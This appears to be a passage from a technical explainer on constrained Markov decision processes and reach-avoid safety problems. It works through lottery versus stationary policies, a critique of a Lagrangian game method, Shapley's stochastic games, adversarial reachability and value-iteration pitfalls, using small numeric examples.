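In the example, the probability of switching is 0.2/8.2 = 1/41 on each visit to the start. The decision maker tries with probability 40/41 and otherwise gives up for good. A try ends the run one time in ten, so the run ends with probability 4/41 on each visit, which is four times the probability of giving up. The decision maker therefore waits forever in one run in five and the other four end, just as with a single coin toss at the start.

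If y and z prescribe the same action probabilities in every state where both are positive, the two policies are identical, so the switch has no effect and the decision maker needs no memory. Omidi and colleagues also note that a stationary policy is enough whenever the safety limit isn't binding.

The second example has six states and requires a safety probability of 0.85. The policy used before the switch reaches the target with probability 0.5905 but is safe with probability only 0.8125. The policy used afterwards is safe with probability 0.9574 but reaches the target with probability only 0.3832. Switching between them keeps the system safe with probability exactly 0.85 and reaches the target with probability 0.5369.

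Krass and Vrieze also prove that a stationary policy is always sufficient if the modeller adds certain states and actions to the process. In the three-state example, the modeller could add an absorbing "parked" state, which records the choice to park, and an action that leads to it. An optimal stationary policy then parks with probability 1/41 on each visit to the start and tries otherwise.

### Ávila and Junca's stationary policies

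Ávila and Junca (2019), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, had already solved reach-avoid problems with the same linear programme. They read a single stationary policy from the solution by choosing actions in proportion to z in states where z is positive, and in proportion to y elsewhere. In the three-state example, z is positive at the start, but only for the action of waiting. Their rule therefore produces the policy that never tries, although the programme gives an arrival probability of 0.64.

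Their theorem that this policy is optimal fails at the step from the Lagrangian to the constrained problem. At the example's optimal multiplier of 4, always trying gives 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, never trying gives 0, and the lottery gives 0.64 − 4 × 0.16 = 0, so the policy they read off has the right total. Their proof assumes the total is also right at every other multiplier, but at a multiplier of 0, for example, never trying gives 0 and the lottery gives 0.64. Tied actions caused the same difficulty in the two-branch example, except that here a stationary policy cannot produce the required mixture.

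The error affects only the policy. The programme still gives the correct optimal value and correctly determines whether any policy can meet the limit.

The flag that Ávila and Junca add to the state does not solve this problem, because it records an event in the process rather than the decision that a lottery policy has to record.

*Steady-State Policy Synthesis in Multichain Markov Decision Processes* also uses a linear programme to find stationary policies for multichain problems, but claims only that its policy is best within a certain class of stationary policies. The three-state example does not contradict that claim.

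### Memory in model checking

Model checking tests whether a system meets a formal specification. The requirements can be more complicated than reaching a set, such as "every request eventually receives a response". Etessami and colleagues show that a policy may then need both randomness and memory, even if each requirement only has to hold with some positive probability. In their example, the process must have a positive probability of visiting state 1 infinitely often, and likewise for state 2. One action returns it to state 1, and the other sends it to state 2 for good. If the decision maker chooses the second action with a fixed positive probability at every visit to state 1, the process is certain to eventually leave state 1 for good. A deterministic policy also fails, because it commits every run to the same state. The decision maker can meet both requirements by tossing a coin on the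 first visit to state 1 and keeping to the result.

They also prove that finite memory is always enough, even for these broader requirements. For every set of requirements that the decision maker could be certain of meeting from some state onwards, they add an action that commits to meeting them and leads to a new absorbing state. The problem is then to reach absorbing states with given probabilities, and a randomised stationary policy is enough for that. In the original process, the decision maker has to remember the commitment and act on it. The "parked" state in the three-state example works the same way.

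For a fixed set of requirements, the calculation takes time polynomial in the size of the process. Describing the whole trade-off between requirements can take much longer. Etessami and colleagues construct processes with n states and two target sets for which the curve of best trade-offs has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial. A designer can still approximate the curve to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time, or solve the programme for a few safety levels.

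### A ship that can drop anchor

Omidi and colleagues took this last approach in a version of Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship has to sail down a river to a port without hitting the banks or an island, while a random wind pushes it backwards and to one side. In one patch of shallow water, the ship can drop anchor and stay safe forever. The researchers computed the best policy for each of 12 safety levels between 0.65 and 0.95 and compared it with the stationary policy that Ávila and Junca's rule gives for the same solution. Six of the results are below.

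| Safety level δ | Lottery policy reaches port | Stationary policy reaches port | Stationary policy stays safe | Relative gain from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0% |
| 0.6692 | 0.6690 | 0.6204 | 0.7122 | 7.83% |
| 0.7614 | 0.5553 | 0.5115 | 0.7898 | 8.57% |
| 0.8750 | 0.3402 | 0.3402 | 0.8750 | 0% |
| 0.9322 | 0.1600 | 0.1380 | 0.9375 | 15.96% |
| 0.9500 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 | 0.9500 | 0% |

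When the two policies differ, the stationary one is safer than it has to be and arrives less often. The largest relative gain, 15.96%, is an increase of only 2.2 percentage points, from 0.1380 to 0.1600. The largest absolute gain is 4.9 points, at a safety level of 0.6692. The policies did not differ at three of the 12 levels. At 0.65 the limit isn't binding, and at 0.875 and 0.95 the stationary policy meets the limit exactly, probably because any randomising happens where the ship never anchors.

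The comparison policy met the safety level every time, but it may not have been the best stationary policy, so these gains are upper bounds on the advantage over the best one. The losses here are also far from the worst case in the theorem.

The required safety level affected the results much more than the type of policy did. Under the lottery policy at a level of 0.85, the ship reached port with probability 0.40, anchored forever with probability 0.45 and had an accident with probability 0.15. At 0.95, it reached port with probability only 0.08 and anchored forever with probability 0.87.

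All these probabilities are for a simplified model of the river. Omidi and colleagues divided it into a grid of about 5,000 positions and estimated where each steering angle would take the ship from 100 random samples of the wind. An outcome with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, so the model may omit some rare accidents. Omidi and colleagues note that the guarantees of safety and optimality apply to the estimated model and do not automatically extend to the continuous system.

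### Why a ban on randomising makes the problem harder

A designer may prefer a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because it is easier to test and explain. In the warehouse, restricting the choice to such policies raises the cost from 7.25 to 8. The best policy can also be much harder to find under this restriction. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proves that finding the best deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

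The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every node exactly once. In a simple version of the argument, a deterministic policy chooses one exit from each of the network's N nodes. If the route first returns to its starting node after m steps, the discounted number of visits to that node, with discount factor γ, is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ), which is smaller for longer round trips. Suppose the policy must maximise this number without exceeding 1/(1 − γᴺ). A round trip of fewer than N steps exceeds the limit, and a route that never returns gives only 1. The best policy therefore reaches the limit exactly when a round trip through all N nodes exists.

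This difficulty does not come from runs that last forever, because discounting by γ is equivalent to ending each run with probability 1 − γ at every step. If the designer allows randomising, the problem becomes a linear programme solvable in polynomial time, and with one constraint the solution needs to randomise in at most one state.

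## Does treating the multiplier as an opponent solve the problem?

Misra and colleagues try to restore Bellman's principle by treating the Lagrange multiplier as an opponent in a zero-sum game, which they solve one state at a time. The calculation converges under fairly mild conditions. In the two-branch example, however, it gives a policy with a risk of 0.15 from i, which exceeds the budget of 0.125.

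### Shapley's games

A zero-sum Markov game is a Markov decision process with two players, in which one player's cost is the other's gain. At each step, both players observe the state and choose their actions at the same time. The two actions determine the first player's cost and the probability of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

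Suppose a vehicle chooses between a left and a right aisle while an opponent chooses one of them to block. The vehicle receives a penalty of 3 if it meets the block and 1 if it doesn't. If the vehicle always went left, the opponent would always block the left aisle, so each player does best to toss a fair coin. The average penalty is then 2, and neither player can improve it by changing strategy alone. This average is the value of the one-step game, written val.

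Now suppose the game ends after each step with probability 0.5 and is otherwise repeated. Its value v satisfies v = 2 + 0.5v, so v = 4. Shapley's method finds such values by value iteration, with a small game at each state in place of a minimum:

v(s) ← val [ g(s, a, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, a, o) v(s′) ]

Here a and o are the two players' actions, g is the payment, and the sum runs over the states in which the game continues. Starting from v = 0, the estimates in the example are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and the error halves each time.

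Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, explains why this works. Shapley assumed that the game ends at every step with probability at least σ > 0, whatever the players do. Take two estimates of v that differ by at most e. The entries in their one-step games differ by at most (1 − σ)e, because later payments count only if the game continues. The values of two one-step games differ by no more than the largest difference between their entries. Each update therefore multiplies the gap between the estimates by at most 1 − σ, which makes it a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. If no payment exceeds M, the expected total is at most M/σ, which is 6 in the example.

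The players do not need to remember anything, because each can use the optimal probabilities of the current state's one-step game at every visit. *Markov (aka stochastic) games* (Farina, 2024) states this result as a minimax theorem, in which the value is the same whichever player commits to a strategy first, even if both may use only stationary strategies. But in games with a fixed number of steps, the best strategies usually depend on the time left.

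The entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports similar results for games that never stop and are judged by long-run average payments, provided that every pair of stationary strategies produces an ergodic process. A process with an absorbing target and an absorbing unsafe set is not ergodic, so a reach-avoid game has to rely on the chance of stopping instead.

### A multiplier for every state

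A constrained problem becomes a game if the decision maker chooses a policy to minimize V + λ(W − w) and an opponent chooses a single λ ≥ 0 for the whole run to maximize it. The opponent can raise this value without limit if the policy exceeds the risk budget, and does best with λ = 0 if the policy's risk is below the budget. A decision maker who has to commit first will therefore choose the policy with the lowest V among those within the budget.

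Misra and colleagues impose the risk limit from every transient state and give each state s its own multiplier λ(s). At each step, the opponent chooses the multiplier for the current state, and the decision maker pays

d = c(s, a) + λ(s) (k(s, a) − w)

where k(s, a) is again the probability of going straight into the unsafe set. The update is the same as Shapley's, except that the opponent's action is now a price:

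L(s) ← sup over λ(s) ≥ 0 of min over π of [ d + Σ p(s′ | s, π) L(s′) ]

The minimum is over the action probabilities π at s, and d is averaged using those probabilities. Misra and colleagues call the combined operation val. When the values stop changing, the policy that minimises L is the answer.

They use the Gauss-Seidel procedure, which updates the states one after another and uses each new value as soon as it is available. Kushner (2004), in *The Gauss-Seidel Numerical Procedure for Markov Stochastic Games*, proved that this converges for zero-sum Markov games and found it generally faster than updating all states at once. The order of the states affects the speed. In the two-branch example, updating j before i gives the final values in one sweep, while updating i first takes two.

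### The calculation for Haviv's example

At j, action a has a cost of 20 and a risk of 0.05, while action b has a cost of 10 and a risk of 0.1. With a risk budget of 0.125, the payoffs are as follows.

| λ(j) | Action a: 20 − 0.075λ(j) | Action b: 10 − 0.025λ(j) | Lower payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 300 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Both actions are within the budget from j, so raising λ(j) only reduces the opponent's payoff. The opponent chooses λ(j) = 0, the decision maker chooses b, and L(j) = 10.

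From i, the process goes to chain 1 half the time and has an accident there with probability 0.2, so the one-step risk is 0.1. The equation is

L(i) = sup over λ(i) of [ λ(i)(0.1 − 0.125) + 0.5 × 10 ]

The first term is negative for any positive λ(i), so the opponent again chooses zero, and L(i) = 5. (The published equation has an extra factor of 0.5 in that term, which makes no difference to the result.)

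Misra and colleagues conclude that b is optimal from both states and that Bellman's principle is not violated. But 5 is the cost of the best policy when there is no limit. Action b has a risk of 0.15 from i, and Misra and colleagues call it infeasible from i when they introduce the example in the same paper. b is now optimal from both states only because the calculation no longer enforces the limit at i.

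The paper also states that if the problem is feasible, the optimal multipliers should be zero. This is true only if the opponent chooses after the decision maker has committed to a policy with budget to spare. If the opponent chooses first, the multiplier must be high enough to make lower-cost but riskier policies unattractive. If zero were always optimal, a feasible limit could never raise the cost of the best policy, but in this example the limit raises it from 5 to 10.

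### Why the risk at j disappears

L(j) enters the equation for i only as a cost of 10, which leaves out b's risk of 0.1. The multiplier λ(i) applies only to the risk of the step from i, and λ(j), which should penalize the risk at j, is zero. So nothing in the equation for i penalizes the risk that puts b over the budget.

Misra and colleagues start from a Lagrangian in which λ(i) multiplies the total risk from i, including half the risk from j. With λ(i) = 250, λ(j) = 0 and action b, the Lagrangian at i is 5 + 250 × (0.15 − 0.125) = 11.25, while the update gives 250 × (0.1 − 0.125) + 5 = −1.25. The update is 12.5 lower because it omits the penalty for the 0.05 that b adds to the risk from i, which is multiplied by 250. The two calculations can agree on this penalty only if λ(i) = λ(j), and the same restriction affects the proof of the no-gap theorem by Wisniewski and Bujorianu.

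The update also wrongly subtracts the budget w at every step, although the designer allows w only once per run. A vehicle that drives fast in the warehouse takes two steps on average, so a budget of 0.1 gives it an average allowance of 0.2. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's own recursion avoids this error. When all multipliers are equal, it subtracts w times the probability that the run ends at that step. These amounts add up to w because every run ends exactly once.

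Correcting only one of the two errors is not enough, as the results for the two-branch example show:

| Budget subtracted | Multiplier | Value at i | Action at j |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | Chosen separately at each state | 5 | b |
| At every step | One for the whole run | 5 | b |
| Once per run | Chosen separately at each state | Infinite | b, but no solution from i |
| Once per run | One for the whole run | 10 | a |

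The value is infinite because the step from i exceeds its share of the budget. The step ends the run half the time, so it receives half the budget, 0.0625, but its risk is 0.1, and the opponent can therefore raise λ(i) without limit. Choosing a at j would offset the excess, but with separate multipliers, the risk saved at j does not count toward the constraint at i.

### One multiplier, fixed at the start

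The last row of the table shows the valid game, in which the opponent chooses one λ before the run begins and cannot change it. From i, the decision maker's cost is 10 for a, whatever λ is, and 5 + 0.025λ for b. Action a together with any λ of 200 or more is a saddle point, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Switching to b would give the decision maker a cost of at least 10, and changing λ would not affect the cost of a. The state-by-state method selects b with λ = 0, which is not a saddle point because the opponent could gain by raising λ.

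Dynamic programming still works in this game if λ remains part of the calculation at j. The opponent's problem at i is then to maximise

λ(0.1 − 0.125) + 0.5 × min(20 + 0.05λ, 10 + 0.1λ)

which equals min(10, 5 + 0.025λ). The quantity passed back from j is a function of λ instead of the single number 10, so it includes the risk of each action.

The opponent must not be able to revise λ at j, where the best choice under the full budget would be zero. The opponent's choice of λ now has the time inconsistency of the original problem.

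Separate games at each state work if j receives only the 0.05 of the budget that remains. The payoffs at j are then 20 for a and 10 + 0.05λ(j) for b, so the opponent chooses λ(j) of at least 200, the decision maker chooses a, and the cost from i is 10. But the separate games were supposed to remove the difficulty of finding that remaining budget.

### A limit on the risk of each step

The method of Misra and colleagues finds the lowest-cost policy for which, in every state, the probability of entering the unsafe set at the next step is at most w. This is because, by linear programming duality, choosing λ at a single state to maximise the minimum penalised cost gives the same result as minimising cost over the action probabilities whose one-step risk is at most w.

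Bellman's principle holds for this problem because the limit applies to each decision separately. In the two-branch example, the one-step risk is 0.1 at i, and 0.05 or 0.1 at j, depending on the action. All of these are below the limit of 0.125, so the limit has no effect.

A limit on each step can allow a much higher risk over a whole run. Take the warehouse with w = 0.1. The update is

L = sup over λ of min( 2 − 0.09λ + 0.75L, 3 + 0.5L )

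and its solution is L = 6, with λ = 0 and the vehicle always driving fast. The probability of a collision is 0.10 at each step but 0.20 over the trip, which is twice the budget. The warehouse has only one state in which the vehicle makes a decision, so there is no disagreement between starting states for the method to resolve. The optimal policy within the budget drives fast with probability 3/13 and costs 7.25.

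The result also depends on how the modeller divides the process into steps. Suppose we add a state at the entrance to chain 1, so that the process enters the chain in one step and has an accident with probability 0.2 in the next. This changes neither the costs nor the risks. But the one-step risk at the new state is above 0.125, so the opponent can raise the multiplier there without limit, and the value at i becomes infinite. The method gives 5 for the original description and no solution for the new one, while the correct value for a limit that applies from i is 10 in both.

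A designer could still use a one-step limit as a cautious substitute for a limit on total risk. The total risk is at most the one-step limit multiplied by the expected number of steps. No policy in the warehouse takes more than four steps on average, so a one-step limit of 0.1/4 = 0.025 keeps the total risk within 0.1. The best policy under this limit drives fast with probability 1/6 and has a cost of 7.43 and a risk of 0.086. Its cost is only about 2% above the optimum, but the gap could be much larger if some policies took far longer than others.

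Wisniewski and Bujorianu propose a more precise local rule, which they call relative safety. In each state, the one-step probability of entering the unsafe set may be at most q times the one-step probability of entering the target. With q = w/(1 − w), a policy that meets this condition in every state has a total risk of at most w from every state. Their lemma is worded as if the converse also held, but they prove only this direction. The rule is equivalent to choosing a separate multiplier at each state and subtracting the budget once per run.

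In the warehouse, relative safety gives the optimal policy because there is only one state. In larger problems, it can be far too strict. From i, the ratio of unsafe to safe endings at the first step is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, which exceeds q = 1/7, so no policy qualifies. A robot crossing a room would also fail the test wherever it could hit someone in one step but could not yet reach the door, however small the risk.

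### Is chain 1 irrelevant at j?

Misra and colleagues defend their answer by pointing out that a process at j can no longer enter chain 1, so "it does not make sense to consider" the risk there. They also consider it an advantage that the val operator produces policies that depend on the current state, not the initial one.

This argument is reasonable for a different constraint, but the problem in the paper imposes the limit from every transient state, including i, where b exceeds it. To justify b, Misra and colleagues would have to drop the limit at i.

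The argument also addresses a different omission from the one the method makes. It explains why someone at j might ignore chain 1, but the equation for i leaves out the risk at j, which is still ahead. Likewise, in the warehouse, the method leaves out collisions that the vehicle could still have on the same trip.

### The four assumptions

The method usually converges, so convergence is not the problem. Misra and colleagues base their convergence argument on Kushner's proof. They assume that the update is a contraction for every admissible policy with bounded cost, that the Lagrangian is continuous, that a run with bounded cost eventually ends, and that the Lagrangian has a saddle point. Their reasons for these assumptions are partly wrong.

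They say that the process has a positive probability of stopping at any time, so the probabilities of moving to other transient states always add up to less than one. Many reach-avoid problems lack this property. For example, a robot in the middle of a room may be unable to reach either the door or an obstacle in one step, even if it is certain to reach one of them eventually.

Suppose the process always moves from state 1 to state 2, where the run ends with probability 0.5 at each step. If the estimates for both states are too high by 1, one update leaves an error of 1 at state 1 and 0.5 at state 2. The largest error has not shrunk, so the update is not a contraction in the sense Misra and colleagues assume. Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal (2009) warn that this can happen when the probability of stopping may be zero in some states.

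The remedy is the weighted measure of error that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use when every stationary policy eventually ends the run. If we divide the error at state 1 by 1.5, each update shrinks the largest weighted error by at least a third. Kushner's proof for games with a stopping set requires only that the average time to reach that set be bounded, whatever the players do and wherever they start, so eventual absorption is enough in a finite problem of this kind.

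Kushner also assumes that each player chooses from a compact set, which for a single number means a closed, finite range. Multipliers can be arbitrarily large, so they don't meet this condition. If every state has some action whose one-step risk is within the limit, the designer can cap the multipliers at a high enough value without changing the result. If some state has no such action, that state's value grows without bound.

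Misra and colleagues cite the no-gap theorem of Wisniewski and Bujorianu and say that the absence of a duality gap implies Slater's condition and therefore a unique saddle point. In a convex problem, Slater's condition (that a strictly feasible policy exists) implies that there is no gap, but the converse is false. Haviv's example has no strictly feasible policy and more than one saddle point, even though it has no gap for a run that starts at i.

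However, Kushner's proof needs a saddle point only for the game at each state, not for the whole constrained problem. These games have saddle values because the decision maker can randomise over a finite set of actions. If the multipliers are capped and every state has an action within the one-step limit, the method converges, but to the solution of a problem with a limit on each step.

### Learning with a log barrier

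Misra and colleagues also propose a version for a decision maker who does not know the transition probabilities or costs. It is based on Q-learning, which estimates the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. This estimate is written Q(s, a). After each observed step, the learner moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest Q value in the next state.

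The opponent disappears from this version. A logarithmic barrier takes its place, and the objective becomes

V − (1/l) log(w − W)

where l > 0 sets the accuracy. The barrier term grows without limit as the risk W approaches the budget from below, so a policy that minimises the total stays strictly inside the budget. A larger l gives a closer approximation to the constrained problem. The implied multiplier is 1/(l(w − W)), which rises as the remaining margin shrinks.

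The barrier works well in the warehouse if the risk of each policy is known. With a budget of 0.1 and l = 10, the best policy has a risk of 0.092 and a cost of 7.35. With l = 100, the risk is 0.0992 and the cost is 7.26, compared with an optimum of 7.25. The two methods in the paper solve different problems, because the barrier applies to the total risk and so rules out driving fast all the time, which the state-by-state game selected.

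A barrier requires strict feasibility, which Haviv's example lacks. For every choice of l, action a from i makes the barrier infinite because its risk is exactly 0.125, and action b makes the logarithm undefined because it exceeds the budget.

The algorithm starts with all Q values at zero and equal probabilities for all actions. At each visit to a state, the learner draws an action from the current policy, updates that action's Q value with a weight of one divided by the number of visits, and records which action now has the lowest value. The new probability of each action is the share of visits at which it had the lowest value.

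Counting in this way could produce a suitable random mixture. In the warehouse, driving fast too often would raise the risk and therefore the multiplier, which would make slow driving the better action and increase its share. But this requires the multiplier to respond to the current total risk W, and the published algorithm has no step that estimates W. A designer would have to add one, for example by learning the risk from observed collisions in the same way as the cost. The paper reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how well the algorithm works in practice.

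### What the iteration bound measures

Misra and colleagues describe their main result for the learning algorithm as a lower bound on the number of iterations needed to learn the Lagrangian with an error of at most ε. The bound is

T ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × log( (c_M + φ_M/l) / (ε(1 − γ)) )

where γ is the highest probability, over all states, that the run continues for another step, c_M is the largest cost, and φ_M is the largest barrier value.

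The proof writes the Lagrangian as an infinite sum of step costs, each multiplied by the probability that the run is still going, and cuts the sum off after T steps. The remainder is at most (c_M + φ_M/l) × γᵀ/(1 − γ), and the bound on T keeps it within ε. So T is the number of steps a planner has to include in the sum when the probabilities are already known. The proof does not use the Q values, the learning rate, the number of visits to each state or the randomness of the observations, so it gives no guarantee about learning.

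In the warehouse, γ is 0.75 and the largest cost is 3. If l is large enough for us to ignore the barrier, an error of 0.1 requires T to be at least 19.2, rounded up to 20 steps. Leaving out everything after the twentieth step changes the expected cost by less than 0.1. But a learner that observes 20 steps of slow driving, each with a 0.01 probability of a collision, has an 82% chance of seeing no collisions. Estimating that probability to within 0.005 with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 steps.

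Even as a bound on the length of the sum, the formula has three problems. It adds a barrier cost at every step, but the barrier in the objective depends on the total risk and does not split into a sum over steps. The largest barrier value may be infinite, as it is for Haviv's example from i. If any state has no chance of stopping at the next step, γ equals 1 and the formula divides by zero, even when every run is certain to end.

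## What changes when the opponent is a real adversary?

The opponent in Misra and colleagues' game sets the penalty for risk but cannot affect where the process goes next. A real adversary, such as a gust of wind or a driver who cuts in front of the vehicle, can. The players then usually compete over one quantity, such as the probability of reaching the target before the unsafe set. In that case, Bellman's principle holds without a multiplier or a remaining risk budget, although value iteration can still fail.

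### The max-min recursion

Kamgarpour, Ding and colleagues (2011), in *Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Dynamical Games*, study a controller who has N steps to reach the target safely and an adversary who tries to prevent it. At each step, the controller sees the state s and picks an action a. The adversary sees both s and a and then picks d, and the process moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, d). Let Jₙ(s) be the highest probability of success that the controller can guarantee with n steps left. It is 1 in the target set and 0 in the unsafe set, and elsewhere

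Jₙ(s) = max over a of min over d of Σ p(s′ | s, a, d) Jₙ₋₁(s′)

with J₀ = 0 outside the target. The published version has an integral instead of the sum, because the states can be continuous.

The controller has a deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the time left, and succeeds with probability at least the value J whatever the adversary does. The adversary also has a strategy that keeps the probability of success to at most J for every controller policy. The proof requires compact action sets and transition probabilities that vary continuously with both players' actions, but these probabilities may change discontinuously with the state.

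The order of play affects the value. Suppose a vehicle has to choose between two aisles and gets through with probability 0.9 if its aisle is clear and 0.5 if the opponent blocks it. An opponent who sees the vehicle's choice before moving blocks whichever aisle it chose, so the value is 0.5. If both choose at the same time, the vehicle can toss a coin and get through with probability 0.7. The coin doesn't help against an opponent who sees the result before moving. Kamgarpour and colleagues let the opponent see the choice first because this is cautious and because they wanted deterministic policies.

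In one example, a quadrotor has one second to reach a hover region above a moving ground vehicle. The ground vehicle can accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s² in each horizontal direction, and random noise accounts for errors in the flight model. The calculation treats the two directions separately. From some starting positions and speeds, the quadrotor reaches the target range in one direction with probability at least 0.8, no matter how the ground vehicle accelerates. With 0.8 in each direction, the guaranteed probability of reaching both ranges is only 0.64, and the quadrotor may not reach them at the same moment.

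### Why the principle of optimality holds

Improving the controller's chances from a later state can never reduce its chances now, because averages, maxima and minima all preserve order. This is Denardo's monotonicity condition. The best action in the current state does not depend on what happens on other branches.

The two-branch example shows the difference if we ignore costs and maximise the probability of success. From j, action a succeeds with probability 0.95 and action b with probability 0.9, so a is best. It is also best when judged from i, where it gives a success probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875. The risk in chain 1 lowers the value at i but does not change the decision at j. If the designer restores the costs and a risk budget, the conflict returns, with or without an adversary.

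Dynamic programming can underestimate the probability of success when the adversary has a budget shared across steps. Suppose an obstacle blocks one of two successive passages for the whole trip, and the vehicle gets through a clear passage with probability 0.9 and a blocked one with probability 0.5. The true probability of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A recursion that lets the adversary choose separately at each passage allows it to block both, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is a valid lower bound but a very cautious one. A controller that remembers whether the first passage was blocked can also infer whether the second is, which it could not do from the vehicle's position alone.

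*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies opponents whose choices in different states depend on one another. Such opponents arise when a designer estimates all the transition probabilities from one data set, because the plausible errors are linked. The usual Bellman equation then typically fails, and the controller may need to use the history. Wang and Si prove that a controller that learns the true probabilities quickly enough achieves the best worst-case long-run average reward. To guarantee that such a controller exists, they assume that the best average is the same from every starting state. This assumption fails in reach-avoid problems, where a controller that enters an unsafe state cannot learn from the mistake and try again.

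### Distances instead of probabilities

A designer may not know the probability of each disturbance but may know how large disturbances can get. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask which states allow the controller to reach the target safely under every allowed disturbance. Apart from the disturbance, their process is deterministic. If the controller picks u in state x and the adversary then picks the disturbance d, the next state is f(x, u, d).

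Two functions describe the sets. The function r(x) is positive inside the target and c(x) is positive wherever the system is safe, and each can measure the distance to the edge of its set, with a minus sign outside. A run that reaches the target at time t gets the score

min( γᵗ r(xₜ), the smallest γᵏ c(xₖ) for k from 0 to t )

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The score is positive only if the run is in the target at time t and has been safe up to then. The value V(x) is the best score, over all times t, that the controller can guarantee. It satisfies

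V(x) = min{ c(x), max{ r(x), γ max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

In this equation, one bad moment sets the score for a whole run. A wide margin at other times cannot make up for it, because the equation does not add up values over time.

The discount makes the update a contraction. If two estimates of V differ by at most e, they differ by at most γe after multiplication by γ, and taking the maximum or minimum of each with the same number cannot increase this difference. Value iteration therefore converges to a single solution from any bounded starting estimate. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result for continuous time.

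Discounting changes the size of V here but not its sign, because γᵗ is always positive, whereas in most problems discounting changes what is optimal. Li and colleagues prove that V is positive exactly in the states from which the controller can guarantee safe arrival. Their theorem includes γ = 0, but it fails there because the value then depends only on the current state. An earlier discounted formulation recovered the correct set only as γ approached 1.

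Suppose a vehicle must pass through a narrow gap to reach the dock, and an opponent at the gap may be able to push it into a rack. The values below use γ = 0.9 and invented distances.

| Position | r | c | V without opponent | V with opponent | V with opponent, if the vehicle can wait at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2 | 2 | 0.45 | −0.81 | 0 |
| Gap | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
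| Dock | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rack | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Without the opponent, the vehicle can arrive safely, and the clearance of 0.5 at the gap determines the value at the start. Once the opponent is added, the vehicle can no longer guarantee a safe arrival. If it can wait, its value is 0, because it can stay safe forever but never arrives.

The size of V also gives a latest arrival time and a minimum safety margin, as Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) show in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*. In the example, a value of 0.45 implies arrival within seven steps, because 0.9⁸ is below 0.45, though the vehicle needs only two. After one step, the margin must be at least 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, which is exactly the clearance at the gap.

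The systems have no adversary, but the method divides the state space into cells, and the next state could lie in any of several. Assuming it lies in the worst of these cells gives a lower bound on V, which amounts to treating the rounding error as an opponent. Assuming the best cell gives an upper bound if the controller has finitely many actions. With suitable starting estimates, both bounds are valid after every update, so the designer can stop updating at any time.

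A small γ speeds up convergence but makes the sign of the value hard to determine. If the vehicle arrives after 50 steps, γ = 0.99 multiplies the reward at the target by about 0.6, while γ = 0.5 multiplies it by about 10⁻¹⁵. When Li and colleagues ran value iteration on a grid, they found somewhat different sets for different discount factors, and they suggest that this difficulty is the likely reason.

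### When waiting misleads value iteration

Without the discount, the value of waiting at the start in the last example would have to satisfy V = max(−1, V), with V capped at 2 by the clearance at the start. Every number from −1 to 2 satisfies this equation. Value iteration that begins at 2 stays at 2, and because that value is positive, the method wrongly certifies a trip that the opponent can make fail.

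The same problem affects probabilities, even without an opponent. In the three-state example from Omidi and colleagues, where the decision maker stays or tries and β is the share of accidents among finished runs, the highest probability of reaching the target must satisfy

V = max( V, 0.9V + 0.1(1 − β) )

The second term is no larger than V whenever V is at least 1 − β, so every number from 1 − β to 1 is a solution. With β = 0.2, iteration from 0 gives 0.08, 0.152, 0.217 and so on, approaching the correct value of 0.8, while iteration from 1 stays at 1. Under the equation, the decision maker can keep a probability of 1 by staying, but a process that stays forever never reaches the target.

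*Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to end components, which are sets of states that the process can move around in forever if the players choose suitable actions. When only the decision maker has choices, every number from the value of the best exit up to 1 solves the equations on such a set. The true probability is always the smallest solution, so iteration from 0 converges to it. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) notes that if there are no end components apart from the final states, the solution is unique and the starting estimate does not matter.

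Even the correct value can give the wrong policy. At V = 0.8, staying and trying have the same value, so a program that breaks the tie arbitrarily may return a policy that stays forever.

### Interval iteration

Iteration from 0 is safe, but it does not show when to stop. Most programs stop when an update changes the estimates by less than some tolerance. *Reachability in MDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2014) gives an example where this rule fails badly. A process starts in the middle of a line, with the target at one end and a dead end at the other. After each step away from the middle, it either continues outwards or returns to the middle, with equal probability. By symmetry, it reaches the target half the time. If each end is ten steps away, the estimate for the middle after ten updates is 1/1,024, and the tenth update changed no estimate by more than that. A program with a tolerance of 0.001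 would stop there and report about 0.001 instead of 0.5.

Interval iteration runs value iteration from 0 and from 1 at the same time. The true values always lie between the two sets of estimates, so the program can stop when the estimates are close enough. In one test, the method took 10,548 steps to place the answer between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

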